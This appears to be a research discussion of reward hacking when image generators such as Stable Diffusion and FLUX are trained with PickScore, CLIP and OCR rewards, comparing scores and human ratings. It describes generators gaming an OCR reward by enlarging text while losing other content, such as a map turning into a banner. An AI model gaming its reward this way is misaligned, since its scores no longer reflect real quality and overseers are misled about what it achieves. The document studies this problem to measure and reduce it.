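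| Version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | OCR score for requested text | PickScore | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, without guidance | 0.12 | 20.51 | 0.237 |
| Original, with guidance | 0.59 | 22.34 | 0.285 |
| Version with the highest PickScore | 0.60 | 23.62 | 0.257 |
| Version with the highest OCR score | 0.96 | 21.94 | 0.280 |

The version in the third row was presumably trained on PickScore, since its PickScore is much higher than the others'. Its OCR score rose from 0.12 to 0.60, so the training didn't damage requested text, but guidance achieves almost exactly the same score without training. The simplest explanation is that PickScore training made the generator follow its prompts more closely, including requests for text.

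The earlier near-zero text score that Liang and colleagues found for the same generator came from running it without guidance, so the score understates how well the generator normally renders text.

The version with the highest PickScore had a lower CLIP score than the original with guidance. If PickScore had kept a large bonus for displayed prompt words and training had exploited it, CLIP would probably have given those pictures higher scores too. But training also changed other features, such as style, and those changes could have lowered the CLIP score by more than the words raised it.

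When Liang and colleagues used CLIP score as the only reward, the average cosine for Stable Diffusion 1.5 rose from 0.225 to 0.343. That increase is about three times the drop that followed when researchers painted caption words out of web images. Part of it probably made up for the lack of guidance. Liang and colleagues describe reward hacking with preference-trained scorers as a collapse into recurring styles, colours and visual templates. Running a text spotter on their generated images would show whether those templates include writing.

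Ban and colleagues also trained FLUX.2 on PickScore alone. The trained model was worse than the original from the first checkpoint they evaluated, and it became less faithful to the prompts as training continued. They report missing content, which is a different fault from added text. They also tried an existing five-stage recipe that used PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP score in every stage and an OCR reward in one. The model trained with that recipe won only 29.0% of comparisons with the original.

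Researchers have seldom counted how often writing appears in these images, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that it doesn't happen. *StepX-OPD* notes that a 2026 catalogue of failures in this kind of training, apparently the one by Hong and colleagues, does not list rendered text.

For prompts from the PickScore benchmark that don't call for text, *StepX-OPD* also counts the pictures in which software detects text, and how many of these repeat a word from the prompt. Suppose a generator produces 20 pictures with text before PickScore training, 5 of them with a prompt word. If these numbers rose to 40 and 10, training would have encouraged writing in general. If they rose to 40 and 25, prompt words would have become more common than other writing, as one would expect if PickScore gave them a bonus.

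The count before training matters because generators add text even when they aren't trained to raise a score. *StepX-OPD* reports that Stable Diffusion, when prompted for a photo of a human, sometimes produces an image with prominent text, and occasionally that image has no person in it.

### Oversized letters under an OCR reward

Rewarding a generator only for correct text has the opposite drawback, because the lettering can crowd out the rest of the picture. Wang and colleagues studied this with FLUX.1-dev and Flow-GRPO, a training method that compares several pictures generated from the same prompt and reinforces those with higher rewards. Their OCR reward measured how well software could read the requested text.

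The average OCR score rose from 0.58 to 0.87 after 160 training steps and to 0.95 after 400. The letters became larger and straighter, and other details disappeared. In one example, a map turned into a giant banner and lost all its map elements.

Large, straight letters are easier for the software to recognise. Wang and colleagues show a picture with slanted text that people could read correctly but that scored only 0.50. The version trained with Flow-GRPO got the full score for the same prompt by making the text large and level.

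The researchers asked 21 participants to judge 20 sets of four pictures, to see whether people also preferred the pictures that the software scored highly. The table includes GDRO, the training method that Wang and colleagues propose. The last three columns give each version's share of the votes.

| Version | OCR score | Most accurate text | Best match with the prompt | Best quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
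| Original FLUX.1 | 0.58 | 1.9% | 26.7% | 33.1% |
| GDRO | 0.87 | 5.5% | 33.1% | 33.8% |
| Flow-GRPO, 160 steps | 0.87 | 3.8% | 16.9% | 17.9% |
| Flow-GRPO, 400 steps | 0.95 | 6.2% | 9.5% | 8.1% |
| Tie between the trained versions | | 82.6% | 13.8% | 7.1% |

Participants usually found the text equally accurate in the three trained versions, so raising the OCR score from 0.87 to 0.95 brought little visible improvement in spelling, while votes for overall quality and match with the prompt fell sharply. The two versions that scored 0.87 also differed considerably, so the reward alone doesn't determine how much a generator's images worsen in other ways. GDRO trains only on pictures made beforehand, which may make it less likely to find shortcuts, though Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prevent reward hacking completely.

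A CLIP-based score might also encourage large letters, because CLIP works with small pictures in which fine print disappears. But it also responds to the objects in the picture, so removing them would often lower the score. An OCR reward doesn't penalise removing objects, though adding a general preference score can partly correct this. When Liang and colleagues rewarded a generator only for drawing the requested objects, the backgrounds became simple or disappeared. Adding HPS as a second reward produced richer scenes, but the generator could still end up relying on shortcuts if training continued long enough.

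An OCR reward also needs to discourage repeated words. Sun, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *VAR RL Done Right*, did this when they trained a generator called NextFlow. If a word appears more than once, their reward uses the lowest of the OCR software's confidence values for it, so another copy cannot raise the reward. They also subtract

$$0.6 \cdot \frac{D}{n_{\text{image}} + n_{\text{request}}},$$

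where $D$ counts the surplus or missing characters, regardless of order, and the denominator adds the number of characters in the image's text to the number requested. If a sign should read OPEN but reads OPEN OPEN, there are four surplus letters and twelve letters in total, so the penalty is 0.2. The highest possible reward is 2.

After training, NextFlow rendered 78.4% of the requested words correctly on a text benchmark, up from 55.4%, and its CLIPScore rose from 0.807 to 0.822. The higher CLIPScore is consistent with CLIP scoring images higher when they display requested words, although other changes in the pictures could also have contributed. The penalty depends on the number of characters, not their size, so it would not by itself stop a generator from enlarging the letters, as Flow-GRPO's generator did.
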